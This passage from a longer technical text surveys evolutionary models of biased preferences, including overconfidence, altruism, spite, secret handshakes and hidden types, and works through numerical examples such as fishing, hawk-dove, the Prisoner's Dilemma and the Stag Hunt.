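Heifetz and colleagues apply the theorem to a game in which an agent that puts in effort *x* against an opponent's effort *y* earns

(α − *b*·*y* − *x*)·*x*.

Here α measures how productive effort is, and *b*, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the opponent's effort reduces the agent's return. Alger's two fishers play this game with α = 10 and *b* = 0.5. The distortion is a perceived bonus of τ per unit of effort, so an agent with a positive τ acts as if α were higher than it is. Heifetz and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

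With α = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the effort that looks best to an agent is (1 + τ − 0.5*y*)/2. Two accurate agents each put in 0.4 and earn 0.160. The next table shows how an agent does against an accurate opponent as the agent's bonus grows. The loss is how much less the agent would earn if the opponent stayed at 0.4, and the gain is how much the agent gets back because the opponent reduces its effort.

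| Bonus τ | Own effort | Opponent's effort | Cost | Gain | Objective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 0.05 | 0.427 | 0.393 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.1607 |
| 0.10 | 0.453 | 0.387 | 0.0028 | 0.0030 | 0.1602 |
| 0.20 | 0.507 | 0.373 | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | 0.1554 |

An overconfident agent with a bonus of 0.05 works harder than an accurate one. This makes effort less rewarding for the opponent, who cuts back. The agent gains twice as much from the opponent's reduced effort as it loses by working too hard. With a bonus of 0.2, the loss is sixteen times as large but the gain is less than five times as large, so the agent does worse than an accurate one, and only moderate overconfidence is an advantage.

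The opponent only has to see the agent's effort and have time to respond before most of the payoffs arrive; it doesn't have to know how the agent perceives its payoffs. Suppose both start at an effort of 0.4 and take turns adjusting to each other's last effort. The agent with a bonus of 0.05 moves to 0.425, and the accurate opponent replies with 0.394. After one more exchange, both are within 0.001 of their equilibrium efforts.

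Alger describes similar models in biology, in which an animal inherits a rule, *x* = ρ − λ·*y*, that sets its effort *x* in response to its partner's last effort *y*. The two animals take turns responding until their efforts settle, and selection acts on ρ and λ. An overconfident agent in the present game follows such a rule with a higher ρ than an accurate agent.

As overconfident agents spread, they meet each other more often. Heifetz and colleagues prove that under payoff-monotonic dynamics everyone ends up with the same bonus,

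τ* = *b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²),

which is about 0.053 in this case. The population converges because the best bonus depends only slightly on the opponent. Suppose that agents start out with bonuses between −0.5 and 0.5.

1. The best bonus is 0.063 against an opponent at −0.5 and 0.045 against an opponent at 0.5. Against anyone else it lies in between.
2. An agent with a bonus above 0.063 does worse against every opponent than an agent at 0.063, so selection removes it. Agents below 0.045, including accurate ones, disappear in the same way.
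3. Against the opponents who remain, the best bonus is always between 0.052 and 0.053. Selection removes everyone outside this narrower range, and the range keeps shrinking towards τ*.

When everyone has this bonus, each agent puts in 0.421 and earns 0.155, less than the 0.160 that accurate agents earned. A misperception can therefore spread even though it leaves everyone who holds it worse off. An accurate mutant couldn't spread, because it would earn only 0.154 against opponents who expect it to hold back and so put in 0.428. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an overconfident agent earns more than an accurate one against either kind of opponent, but two overconfident agents earn less than two accurate ones.

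If *b* is −0.5, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. Two accurate agents each put in 0.667 and earn 0.444. The bonus settles at about 0.091, which raises effort to 0.727 and the payoff to 0.463. With equal effort, the most each could earn is 0.5. Accurate agents fall short of this because each ignores the benefit of its effort to the other, and overconfidence partly makes up the shortfall.

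The bonus disappears only if *b* is exactly zero, but it can be tiny. With *b* = 0.01 and α = 1, it is about 0.000025, and a bonus that small would be hard to distinguish from accurate perception. The bonus also shrinks if agents sometimes face a task in which the other agent's effort has no effect on them, a case Heifetz and Spiegel consider. With *b* = 0.5, the stable bonus falls from 0.053 to 0.026 if half of all tasks are like this, and to 0.005 if nine in ten are. The theorem rules out a population of perfectly accurate agents in such cases, but it is compatible with one in which nobody's errors matter much.

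### Altruism and spite in the externality game

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, had earlier asked whether selection favours agents who care about each other's payoffs. Their model uses the same base game in a different notation, in which an agent earns

(*m* + κ·*y* − *x*)·*x*.

The constant *m* replaces α, and κ replaces −*b*. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this game the externality game because κ determines whether one agent's effort helps or harms the other. An agent now adds γ times the other's payoff to its own when it chooses, instead of adding a bonus for effort. The agent is altruistic if γ is positive and spiteful if γ is negative.

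Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1, so where κ is negative they found that selfishness is stable. Possajennikov (1999), in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, studied negative weights as well and found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. For κ between −1 and 1, the stable weight is

γ* = κ/(2 − κ).

If a rare mutant raises its effort by one unit in a population where everyone else has weight γ, its opponent responds by changing its own effort by *s* = κ(1 + γ)/2 units.

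1. Extra effort changes the mutant's objective payoff directly at the rate *m* + κ*y* − 2*x*, and through the opponent's response at the rate κ*x*·*s*. The mutant's objective payoff is highest where these two add up to zero.
2. The mutant chooses effort by its own utility. It stops where *m* + κ*y* − 2*x*, plus its weight times κ*y*, equals zero, since κ*y* is the effect of its extra effort on the opponent's payoff.
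3. If γ is stable, a mutant with the same weight as everyone else must already be at the effort that is best for its objective payoff. Both conditions then hold with *x* = *y*, which is possible only if γ = *s*.
4. Solving γ = κ(1 + γ)/2 gives γ = κ/(2 − κ).

The stable weight an agent puts on the other's payoff therefore equals the degree to which the other's effort responds to the agent's own. Alger gives a general version of this condition for symmetric games with smooth payoffs.

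In the fishing example, where accurate fishers put in 4 and earn 16 each, κ is −0.5 and the stable weight is −0.2. When a spiteful fisher with this weight meets an accurate one, the spiteful fisher puts in 4.21 and earns 16.07, while the accurate one cuts back to 3.95 and earns 15.58. Once everyone is this spiteful, each puts in 4.17 and earns 15.6. If the fishers had become overconfident instead, each would earn 15.5, so the outcome depends on which kind of distortion arises by mutation.

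With κ = 0.5 and *m* = 1, the stable weight is 1/3. The next table gives the objective payoff of the agent named on the left.

| | Against an accurate agent | Against an altruist |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| **Altruist** | 0.446 | 0.469 |

When an altruist meets an accurate agent, the accurate agent earns 0.465 and the altruist 0.446. Altruism still spreads, because selection depends on each type's average earnings across all its encounters, and altruists earn more than accurate agents do against either kind of opponent. The first altruists gain because accurate opponents work harder when they see that the altruist will. Alger and Weibull stress that altruists do not spread here by helping each other, since the first ones almost never meet.

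As κ approaches 1, so does the stable weight. At a weight of 1, an agent values the other's payoff as much as its own, and the pair maximises its joint payoff. However, according to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), a group of altruists can earn less in equilibrium than a selfish or even a spiteful group, but only if the equilibrium actions are unstable.

These weights are stable only against other weights of the same kind. When DiGiovanni and colleagues also let agents commit to a fixed effort regardless of whom they meet, agents with the weight κ/(2 − κ) are no longer the only ones that can resist mutants.

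### Complements, substitutes and the direction of the bias

In the examples so far, selection favours overconfidence whether effort helps or harms the other agent, but it favours altruism in one case and spite in the other. The difference comes from how the opponent responds. Actions are *strategic substitutes* if more effort by one agent makes extra effort less worthwhile for the other, which then does less, and *strategic complements* if it makes extra effort more worthwhile, so that the other does more. Fishing in a common lake involves substitutes, and teamwork often involves complements.

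Heifetz and Spiegel study agents who overestimate or underestimate the return to their own actions, whom they call optimists and pessimists. Their result covers a broad class of symmetric games in which each pair of agents has a single equilibrium. In these games, the population converges to one level of bias, which equals

(effect of the opponent's effort on one's own payoff) × (change in the opponent's effort per unit of one's own).

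The population therefore becomes optimistic if the two factors have the same sign and pessimistic if their signs differ. In the fishing example, with efforts and payoffs scaled so that α = 1, the first factor is about −0.21 and the second is −0.25. Their product is the bonus of 0.053. In the externality game the two factors always have the same sign, so pessimism never evolves there.

Pessimism can evolve when people contribute to something they share. Suppose two neighbours maintain a drainage ditch. If their efforts add up to *S*, each gets a benefit of *S* − *S*²/4, and a neighbour who puts in *x* bears a cost of *x*²/2. One neighbour's effort raises the other's payoff but lowers the other's best level of effort, so the two factors have opposite signs. Two accurate neighbours each put in 0.5 and earn 0.625. A pessimist who underestimates the return to each unit of effort by 0.2 puts in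 only 0.35 against an accurate neighbour, who makes up part of the shortfall by putting in 0.55. The pessimist earns 0.636. The population settles at this same level of pessimism, with everyone putting in 0.4 and earning 0.56.

In an arms race, the signs are opposite for a different reason. A country's weapons lower its rival's payoff but lead the rival to buy more weapons. A country that visibly undervalues weapons buys fewer, and its rival then buys fewer too. If both countries undervalue weapons, neither falls behind and both save money.

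The rule for altruism and spite is simpler because it depends only on whether the players' efforts are complements or substitutes. Altruists already take into account whether effort helps or harms the other player, working harder than accurate agents if it helps and less hard if it harms. Alger reports that the stable weight on the other player's payoff is positive with complements and negative with substitutes.

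| One's effort | Opponent's response to more effort | Example | View of own effort | Concern for the other | Payoffs when all are biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the other | Does less | Fishing in a common lake | Optimism | Spite | Lower |
| Helps the other | Does more | Teamwork | Optimism | Altruism | Higher |
| Harms the other | Does more | Arms race | Pessimism | Altruism | Higher |
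| Helps the other | Does less | Shared ditch | Pessimism | Spite | Lower |

The last column follows from the two before it if the biases are small. Near the accurate equilibrium, a small change in an agent's own effort hardly affects its payoff, so the effect on its payoff comes mainly from the change in the other agent's effort. Each agent's bias changes its effort in the direction that helps the other agent when efforts are complements and harms the other agent when they are substitutes.

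In the externality game, an agent changes its effort by κ(1 + γ)/2 for each unit of the other's effort, so strong spite (γ below −1) reverses the direction of its response. Possajennikov therefore treats complementarity as depending partly on which preferences evolve.

Heifetz and Spiegel compare the evolved bias with the advantage of moving first. If a fisher could fix its effort before an accurate opponent chose, it would pick 4.29, expecting the opponent to respond with 3.93. The best level of overconfidence against an accurate opponent produces these same efforts. When both fishers are overconfident, each acts as if it were moving first, and they overfish.

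Heifetz and Spiegel's theory is meant to help explain why so many people are too optimistic. Among other evidence, they cite a 1988 survey of new entrepreneurs. A third of them were certain they would succeed, although on average they gave businesses like theirs only a 59 per cent chance. But the theory predicts optimism only where the two factors have the same sign, so it could explain a general tendency to optimism only if the interactions that mattered most for selection were like fishing or teamwork rather than maintaining a ditch or an arms race. Heifetz and Spiegel also note that people differ in how optimistic they are, whereas everyone in the model ends up the same.

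The model also needs an explanation of why optimists don't learn from their results. Heifetz and Spiegel suggest that optimists dismiss a fixed share of bad outcomes as flukes. Suppose that α is 1.5 in good periods and 0.5 in bad ones, and that both are equally common. Someone who counts every period eventually learns that α averages 1, but someone who ignores 19 per cent of the bad periods comes to believe that it averages about 1.05, almost exactly the stable bias for *b* = 0.5. More experience doesn't correct the error, because the person keeps ignoring the same share of bad periods. If optimism is an advantage, selection also favours the faulty way of learning that sustains it.

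### When biased and accurate agents coexist

In all these examples, one level of bias takes over. A misperception can also spread to only part of a population, when it helps against accurate opponents but not against others who share it. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a hawk-dove game, in which two agents compete for something and each can fight (hawk) or give way (dove).

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
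|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Two accurate agents each play hawk with probability 2/3 and earn 2/3 on average. A mutant that overvalues fighting enough will always play hawk. An accurate opponent who recognises this mutant plays dove, because against a hawk, dove earns 0 and hawk earns −1. The mutant then earns 4. But when two such mutants meet, both fight and each loses 1.

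If a share μ of the population always fights, the fighters earn 4 − 5μ on average, while accurate agents earn (2/3)(1 − μ). These are equal at μ = 10/13, or about 77 per cent. The fighters' share grows when it is below this level and shrinks when it is above. At this level, both types earn about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.67 when all agents were accurate. Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that such mixtures can be stable in games with a "bully" action, which earns more against each of its best replies than that reply earns in return.

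Konrad (2002) finds in *Altruism and Envy in Contests* that altruists and envious people who meet in contests do better than a population of narrowly rational individuals. If only these two types exist, a particular mixture of them is evolutionarily stable.

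## Cooperation among agents who recognise each other's valuations

A slightly overconfident fisher works slightly harder, but many choices don't allow such small adjustments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An agent that misjudges each payoff by less than half a unit still defects, so it has as many offspring as an accurate agent.

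Larger errors can change what an agent does. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, there are four types of agent, depending on which action the agent prefers against a cooperator and which against a defector. *Unconditional cooperators* cooperate in both cases, and *unconditional defectors*, which include accurate agents in this game, defect in both. *Conditional cooperators* do what the other player does, and *conditional defectors* do the opposite. Two conditional cooperators who recognise each other can both cooperate without either wanting to defect.

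### When mutation can produce any utility

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied symmetric games with finitely many actions. They assumed that mutation can produce any utility function and, in their main case, that agents know each other's utilities before they act. They proved that under these assumptions a stable population must earn the *efficient* payoff, the highest that any strategy earns against itself. This payoff is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and 2 in the hawk-dove game of the previous section.

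To see why, suppose that residents earn *v* against each other and that the efficient payoff *v*\* is higher.

1. Let a few mutants appear who value all outcomes equally. Whatever the other player does, such a mutant is content with any action.
2. When a mutant meets a resident, it is an equilibrium for both to act as two residents would. The resident faces the same behaviour as before, and the mutant has no reason to change. Both earn *v*.
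3. When two mutants meet, it is an equilibrium for both to play the efficient strategy. Both earn *v*\*.
4. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, they earn ε(*v*\* − *v*) more than residents on average, so the residents are not even neutrally stable.

Mutants with the same utility could also play less profitable equilibria, but a population counts as stable only if it withstands them whichever equilibrium they play.

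Robson had used this idea in 1990 for agents who inherit actions instead of utilities. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, a mutant carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and looks for the same signal in others. It plays the better action when it finds the signal and copies the residents when it doesn't. Economists call this the *secret handshake*. In the stag hunt, where two stag hunters earn 3 each and hare hunters earn 1, these mutants hunt stag with each other and hare with residents. If they make up 1 per cent of a population of hare hunters, they earn 1.02 on average, against 1 for the residents. If offspring are proportional to payoffs, the mutants need about 26 generations to reach 2 per cent, but only about 30 more to outnumber the residents.

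In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Robson's mutants bring about cooperation only temporarily, because a later mutant can carry the signal and defect against everyone who trusts it. If agents observe each other's utilities directly, there is no separate signal to copy, and cooperation can last. Suppose that residents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other player is certain to cooperate, but prefer to defect if there is any chance that the other will defect. They can cooperate with each other and earn 3. Residents defect against a mutant that defects even occasionally, so it earns at most 1. No mutant therefore earns more than 3 against residents.

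Conditional cooperators with a stronger wish to match the other player are more vulnerable to mutants. If they value matching at 1 and failing to match at 0, they still prefer to cooperate with someone who defects 40 per cent of the time. A mutant that defects that often earns 3.8 against them.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma thus requires misperception, since accurate agents always defect. In the stag hunt, accurate agents can earn the efficient payoff by hunting stag together. Dekel and colleagues' theorem therefore restricts how a stable population behaves without requiring any particular utility.

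### What the efficiency result rules out

The biases in the previous section were stable only because mutants could differ from residents in just one respect, such as how overconfident or how altruistic they were. None of these biases gives the efficient payoff.

| Game and bias | Payoff if all are accurate | Payoff at the stable bias | Efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, overconfidence | 16 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
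| Fishing, spite | 16 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Teamwork, altruism | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| Shared ditch, pessimism | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.667 |
| Hawk-dove, some always fight | 0.67 | 0.15 | 2 |

The secret handshake also works in the fishing game, although Dekel and colleagues' theorem does not cover games with a continuous range of efforts. Suppose a mutant fisher cares only about matching the other's effort. A spiteful resident puts in 4.17 against it, as it would against another resident, and the mutant does the same. Two mutants, however, can both put in 3.33 and earn 16.7 each. No fixed weight on the other's payoff would make an agent put in 4.17 against a resident and 3.33 against another mutant, so this mutant could not arise in Possajennikov's model. DiGiovanni and colleagues list his spiteful preferences among those that the efficiency result removes, though they argue that the handshake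 is too complex to be used without some loss of fitness.

In the hawk-dove game, the mutant can copy the agents who always fight, except that it plays dove with its own kind. When two mutants meet, each earns 2, whereas two fighters would each lose 1.

Utilities can also evolve in separate populations with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, prove that a stable outcome must then be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for another. In Acemoglu and Yildiz's game from the previous section, two accurate players earn 1 each, which is not Pareto-efficient because both could earn 2.

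But the handshake fails if residents can treat strangers differently from their own kind. Heller and Mohlin note that in models with signals, residents may already use every available signal, or may respond to an unfamiliar one in a way that leaves the mutant worse off than the residents. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (2009), Herold and Kuzmics allow an agent's utility to depend on the other agent's type. They find that in most games only utilities that discriminate between types can be stable. Such utilities can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives each agent more than the *minmax* payoff, which is the most an agent can get when its opponent tries to minimise it.

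The minmax payoff in the hawk-dove game is 0, because an agent facing a hawk can do no better than play dove. Suppose that residents see the payoffs accurately when they meet each other, and so earn 2/3 on average, but always play hawk against anyone whose utility differs from theirs. A mutant then earns at most 0 against them and cannot spread, even if it would earn 2 with its own kind. The population is stable even though it earns only a third of the efficient payoff. Efficiency therefore depends both on which utilities mutation can produce and on whether residents respond only to a stranger's behaviour or also to its utility.

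### Four types from one altruistic trait

In Salahshour and Couzin's model, agents' utilities differ only in δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that each agent puts on the other's payoff, and everyone knows everyone's δ. The remaining weight, 1 − δ, goes on the agent's own payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each agent *R*, and mutual defection gives each *P*. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*.

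If the other player cooperates, an agent values cooperating at *R*, since both players get *R*, and it values defecting at (1 − δ)*T* + δ*S*. It prefers to cooperate if

δ > δ_C = (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*).

If the other player defects, the agent values cooperating at (1 − δ)*S* + δ*T* and defecting at *P*. It prefers to cooperate if

δ > δ_D = (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

Agents above both thresholds are unconditional cooperators, and agents below both are unconditional defectors. Agents between the two are conditional cooperators if δ_C is the lower threshold, and conditional defectors if δ_D is lower.

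With *T* = 5, *R* = 4.5, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, δ_C is 0.1 and δ_D is 0.2. Defecting against a cooperator raises an agent's payoff by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 4.5, so even a little concern for the other prevents it. Defecting against a defector raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 4, so preventing it takes more concern. An agent with δ = 0.15 cooperates with cooperators but not with defectors. It perceives mutual cooperation as worth 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator as worth 4.25. It perceives mutual defection as worth 1 and being exploited as worth 0.75. To this agent the game looks like a stag hunt, in which the best choice is to do what the other does.

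Two conditional cooperators therefore have more than one equilibrium. They can both cooperate, both defect, or each choose at random. Salahshour and Couzin assume that they choose at random whenever such a *mixed* equilibrium exists. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's odds make the other indifferent between its two actions, so they depend on the other's utility. An agent who faces an opponent with trait δ′ cooperates with probability

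(δ_D − δ′)/(δ_D − δ_C).

In this example, two agents with δ = 0.15 each cooperate half the time. Conditional cooperators cooperate less with the more altruistic among them, because it takes less cooperation to keep a more altruistic opponent indifferent. An agent with δ = 0.12 receives cooperation from other conditional cooperators 80 per cent of the time, and one with δ = 0.18 only 20 per cent.

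### The cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The next table gives the objective payoff of the agent named on the left when *R* = 4.5 and conditional cooperators have δ = 0.15.

| | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1 | 2.625 | 4.5 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

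Salahshour and Couzin started their simulations with 10,000 accurate agents, who all defect. Whenever *R* was above 4, cooperation evolved, but the population went through a cycle in which no type took over permanently.

1. Conditional cooperators appear among the defectors. They earn as much as defectors do against defectors, and more with each other, so they spread. This is a secret handshake, carried out by agents who care a little about others.
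2. Among conditional cooperators, unconditional ones do better. They earn 4.5 because everyone cooperates with them, whereas two conditional cooperators often fail to cooperate with each other.
3. As unconditional cooperators take over, defectors have more agents to exploit. By the payoffs in the table, a rare defector earns more than the average once unconditional cooperators make up about 87 per cent of the population.
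4. Defectors multiply and leave few unconditional cooperators, which gives conditional cooperators the advantage again.

This is compatible with Dekel and colleagues' theorem, which describes populations that settle down but does not guarantee that any population will. In the cycle, accurate agents are not always the only type, but they return each time defectors spread.

When *R* is below 4, cooperation does not evolve. Conditional cooperators exist only if δ_C is less than δ_D, meaning that defecting gains less against a cooperator than it saves against a defector. This requires *R* > *T* + *S* − *P*, which is 4 with these payoffs. With the more familiar *R* = 3, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, and agents between them are conditional defectors, who cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. A defector earns 5 against a conditional defector and does at least as well as either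 other type against every opponent. Salahshour and Couzin liken conditional defectors to people in experiments who punish cooperators, but conditional defectors do not evolve in their own Prisoner's Dilemma.

They conclude that accurate, self-interested rationality is unstable and that agents with evolved altruism solve all the strategic problems of two-action games. The Prisoner's Dilemma with *R* = 3 is an exception to both claims. Accurate agents do as well as any rival in the family, and everyone keeps defecting and earning 1. A broader range of utilities would undermine this defection, because agents who want to match the other player could use the handshake. In a one-parameter family, a population can therefore remain accurate and earn low payoffs, just as it can remain inefficiently biased.

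The restriction also affects the cycle at *R* = 4.5. An agent with δ exactly 0.1 has the cautious utility described earlier. It is indifferent when the other agent is certain to cooperate and prefers to defect otherwise. A population of such agents could cooperate fully and withstand defectors. But a mutation drawn from a continuous range almost never gives a δ of exactly 0.1, and agents with a slightly higher δ sometimes defect against each other.

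The first step of the cycle depends on near-perfect recognition. Suppose that conditional cooperators make up 1 per cent of a population of defectors and always recognise each other, but sometimes mistake a defector for an unconditional cooperator. Each mistake lowers their payoff by 1, and almost everyone they meet is a defector, so they spread only if they make this mistake less than about 1.6 per cent of the time. Failing to see the other agent's utility does less damage, because an agent who sees nothing can defect like everyone else. Dekel and colleagues find that when such failures are rare, stable outcomes without randomisation must still be efficient. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that they assume perfect information. They suggest that small groups and reputations could provide it, and leave uncertainty about others' altruism to future work.

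Salahshour and Couzin also placed agents on a grid where each plays with its four neighbours. The cycles became weaker and defectors rarer, but the average level of cooperation rose only slightly. By contrast, in most models where agents inherit actions, cooperation depends heavily on this kind of spatial structure. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma on the grid, inherited cooperation survived when the number of offspring grew exponentially with payoff, but not when it was proportional to payoff. The altruists cooperated more than the agents with inherited actions in every game they tried. However, the comparison gives the altruists an advantage, as Salahshour and Couzin partly concede, because the agents with inherited actions could not recognise anyone.

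### Snowdrift and Stag Hunt

Salahshour and Couzin ran the same model on two other games. In the Snowdrift game, a version of hawk-dove, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each can shovel or wait. Suppose both get 3 if both shovel and 0 if neither does, while a driver who shovels alone gets 1 and the one who waits gets 5. Then δ_D is −0.25, so every agent in the model shovels if the other waits. δ_C is 0.5, so agents above 0.5 always shovel, while those below it wait if the other shovels. When both agents are below 0.5, they choose at random.

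The rule for mixed equilibria favours the altruist here. Two accurate agents each shovel a third of the time and earn 1.67. An agent with δ = 0.25 also shovels a third of the time against an accurate agent, but the accurate agent shovels two thirds of the time, so the altruist earns 3. With δ = 0.49 the altruist earns 4.28, but with δ = 0.6 it always shovels, so the accurate agent waits and the altruist earns only 1. The best δ is just below the threshold above which the altruist always shovels. Salahshour and Couzin find that the population gathers around this threshold and nearly everyone shovels.

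This success depends on how agents choose between equilibria. The game also has two pure equilibria, in which one driver shovels and the other waits. When Salahshour and Couzin let agents play one of these instead, conditional defectors evolved and formed pairs in which one shovelled and the other waited. Accurate agents are conditional defectors in this game. In such pairs they average 3, the same as two drivers who both shovel, and no altruist does better against them. Accuracy is therefore unstable in the Snowdrift game if agents randomise, but not if they settle on who shovels.

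The range of δ is just as important, because it excludes spite. An agent with δ = −0.3 would always wait, even if the other driver waited too. Agents near the 0.5 threshold would respond by shovelling, so they would get 1 and the spiteful agent would get 5. If these were the only two types, spiteful agents would spread until they made up two thirds of the population and both types earned 1.67 on average, as little as accurate agents who randomise. Bester and Güth missed spite because their range also excluded it.

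In the Stag Hunt, suppose two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. Now δ_C is −0.5 and δ_D is 0.5. Agents above 0.5, the altruists, always hunt stag. All other agents, including accurate ones, hunt stag when paired with an altruist and choose at random when paired with each other. Two accurate agents therefore each hunt stag half the time and earn 1.5 on average, whereas an altruist earns 3 with everyone. Salahshour and Couzin find that these altruists take over and always hunt stag together.

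The altruists' advantage comes entirely from the accurate hunters' failure to coordinate. If accurate hunters always hunted stag together, they would also earn 3, and altruists would have no advantage. The random equilibrium is also unstable. If one hunter starts choosing stag slightly more than half the time, an accurate partner does best to hunt stag every time, and the first hunter should then do the same. Hunters who adjust to each other would therefore tend to settle on both hunting stag or both hunting hare. If they settle on hare, altruists still have an advantage, because accurate hunters who recognise an altruist switch to stag.

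Salahshour and Couzin simulated each game separately, but an agent's δ would govern its choices in all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *R* = 4.5, a δ of 0.15 protects an agent from defectors. In the Snowdrift game the best value is just below 0.5, and in the Stag Hunt any value above 0.5 is enough to get a payoff of 3 with every partner. An agent with δ = 0.6 would do well in the Stag Hunt, but defectors would exploit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and accurate agents would leave it to clear the snow alone in the Snowdrift game.

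Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, reach a similar conclusion for agents who also choose their partners. An agent whose utility is any fixed weighted average of its own payoff and the pair's joint payoff (equivalent to a δ between 0 and 0.5) is at a disadvantage in some game. When types are visible, one kind of agent that prevails in their model puts efficient play first and considers its own payoff only when choosing among efficient outcomes. It cooperates fully with a willing partner, but if that partner takes too large a share, it leaves for one who will divide the gains equally.

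## When payoffs are misperceived in private or the signal is faked

In Acemoglu and Yildiz's game, a row player who overvalues l earns 2 where an accurate one earns 1, because the column player notices the error and chooses R. Suppose instead that column players know how common each type of row player is but can't tell which type they have met. If nearly all row players misperceive, column players choose R against everyone. An accurate mutant then plays r and earns 3, while the misperceivers earn 2.

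Accurate row players therefore leave one and a half times as many offspring as misperceivers. Starting at 1 per cent, they make up two thirds of row players after about 13 generations. Column players then do better with L, since most row players now choose r. Against L an accurate row player earns 1 and a misperceiver earns nothing, so the misperception soon disappears. Players on both sides end up earning 1, down from 2 when the misperception was common.

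Hidden overconfidence fails for the same reason. In the effort game with α = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the bonus settles at 0.053 when overconfidence is visible, and each agent then puts in 0.421 units of effort and earns 0.1551. Opponents who can't recognise an accurate mutant stay at 0.421 instead of working harder against it, so the mutant earns 0.1558 by cutting its effort to 0.395. In general, an agent with a hidden bonus τ earns τ²/4 less than a hidden accurate agent, whatever effort the opponent chooses. The loss is tiny when the bonus is small, but nothing offsets it, so selection pushes the bonus towards zero.

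### What selection restores when types are hidden

Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, prove that when agents meet at random, the population's aggregate play must end up as a Nash equilibrium of the game with objective payoffs, whatever utilities the agents have. If another action earned more against the population's average play, a mutant that preferred that action would spread, since other agents could not recognise it and treat it differently. Under weak further assumptions about the evolutionary process, the outcome must also be a perfect equilibrium, meaning it survives a small chance that players make mistakes.

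Dekel and colleagues likewise find that when types are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and they add that every *strict* equilibrium is stable. In a strict equilibrium, any player who changes its action alone does worse. The stag hunt has two such equilibria, one where everyone hunts stag and one where everyone hunts hare. A population of hare hunters can therefore keep hunting hare, because mutants who prefer to hunt stag can't recognise each other.

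The size of the population matters too. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studies societies that divide into subgroups, under payoff-monotonic dynamics. When types are hidden, preferences for one's own material payoff withstand small disturbances in essentially any standard environment. In many environments they are also globally stable, so selection leads to them even from distant starting points. Both results require many subgroups.

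Population size matters. Suppose that two fishers on one lake are the entire population. If both put in an effort of 4, each earns 16. If one raises its effort to 5, it earns only 15, but the other, still at 4, drops to 14. The harder-working type has lowered its own payoff but still earns more than its rival, even though the rival never responded to it. With a thousand such lakes, the extra effort harms only one of nearly two thousand rivals, and the fisher who works too hard earns 1 less than almost everyone else. Random meetings are as necessary as a large population, because hidden types can still benefit from each other if they meet more often than they would by chance.

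These theorems restore equilibrium behaviour, but not necessarily accurate utilities. For example, an agent that exaggerates the benefit of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma still defects. In the hawk-dove game described earlier, every agent can misperceive its payoffs in equilibrium. Suppose that two thirds of the population overvalue fighting so much that they always play hawk, and the other third fear it so much that they always play dove. A hawk then earns −1 against hawks and 4 against doves, while a dove earns 0 against hawks and 2 against doves, so both average 2/3. Aggregate play is the same as among accurate agents who each play hawk two thirds of the time, and an accurate mutant could earn no more than 2/3 either.

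Such a population does well only as long as its circumstances stay the same. If fights became more damaging, so that each hawk lost 4 instead of 1, accurate agents would immediately fight less. The agents who always fight would keep fighting and lose 4/3 per meeting on average, until selection had made them rarer.

Accurate preferences may also fail to keep a population at a given equilibrium, because accurate agents may change their behaviour once mutants arrive. Tu and Juang find that stable accurate preferences can support an equilibrium if it is strict, is the game's only equilibrium, or has every player using all of their actions with positive probability.

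### Types that others sometimes see

Between perfect observation and complete secrecy, the outcome depends on whether small biases can affect behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues return to the effort game and let the players know each other's types in a share 1 − ρ of meetings. In the remaining share ρ, each player knows only how common the types are. Under payoff-monotonic dynamics, everyone ends up with the bonus

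τ* = 2(1 − ρ)*b*²α/(8 + 4*b* − 2*b*² − ρ*b*³).

With α = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the bonus falls from 0.053 when every meeting is open to 0.026 when half are. It is 0.005 when one meeting in ten is open, and reaches zero only when none are. These figures are close to those for overconfident agents who carry out some of their tasks alone, because an agent gains nothing from its bias when its opponent can't see its type or when it has no opponent.

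The formula follows from comparing what a slightly larger bonus does in each kind of meeting.

1. In a hidden meeting, the opponent's effort does not depend on the agent's type. Raising the bonus lowers the agent's payoff at the rate τ/2, which is zero for an accurate agent.
2. In an open meeting, the opponent cuts back. When everyone has the bonus τ, raising one agent's bonus increases its payoff at a rate of about 0.027 − 0.507τ.
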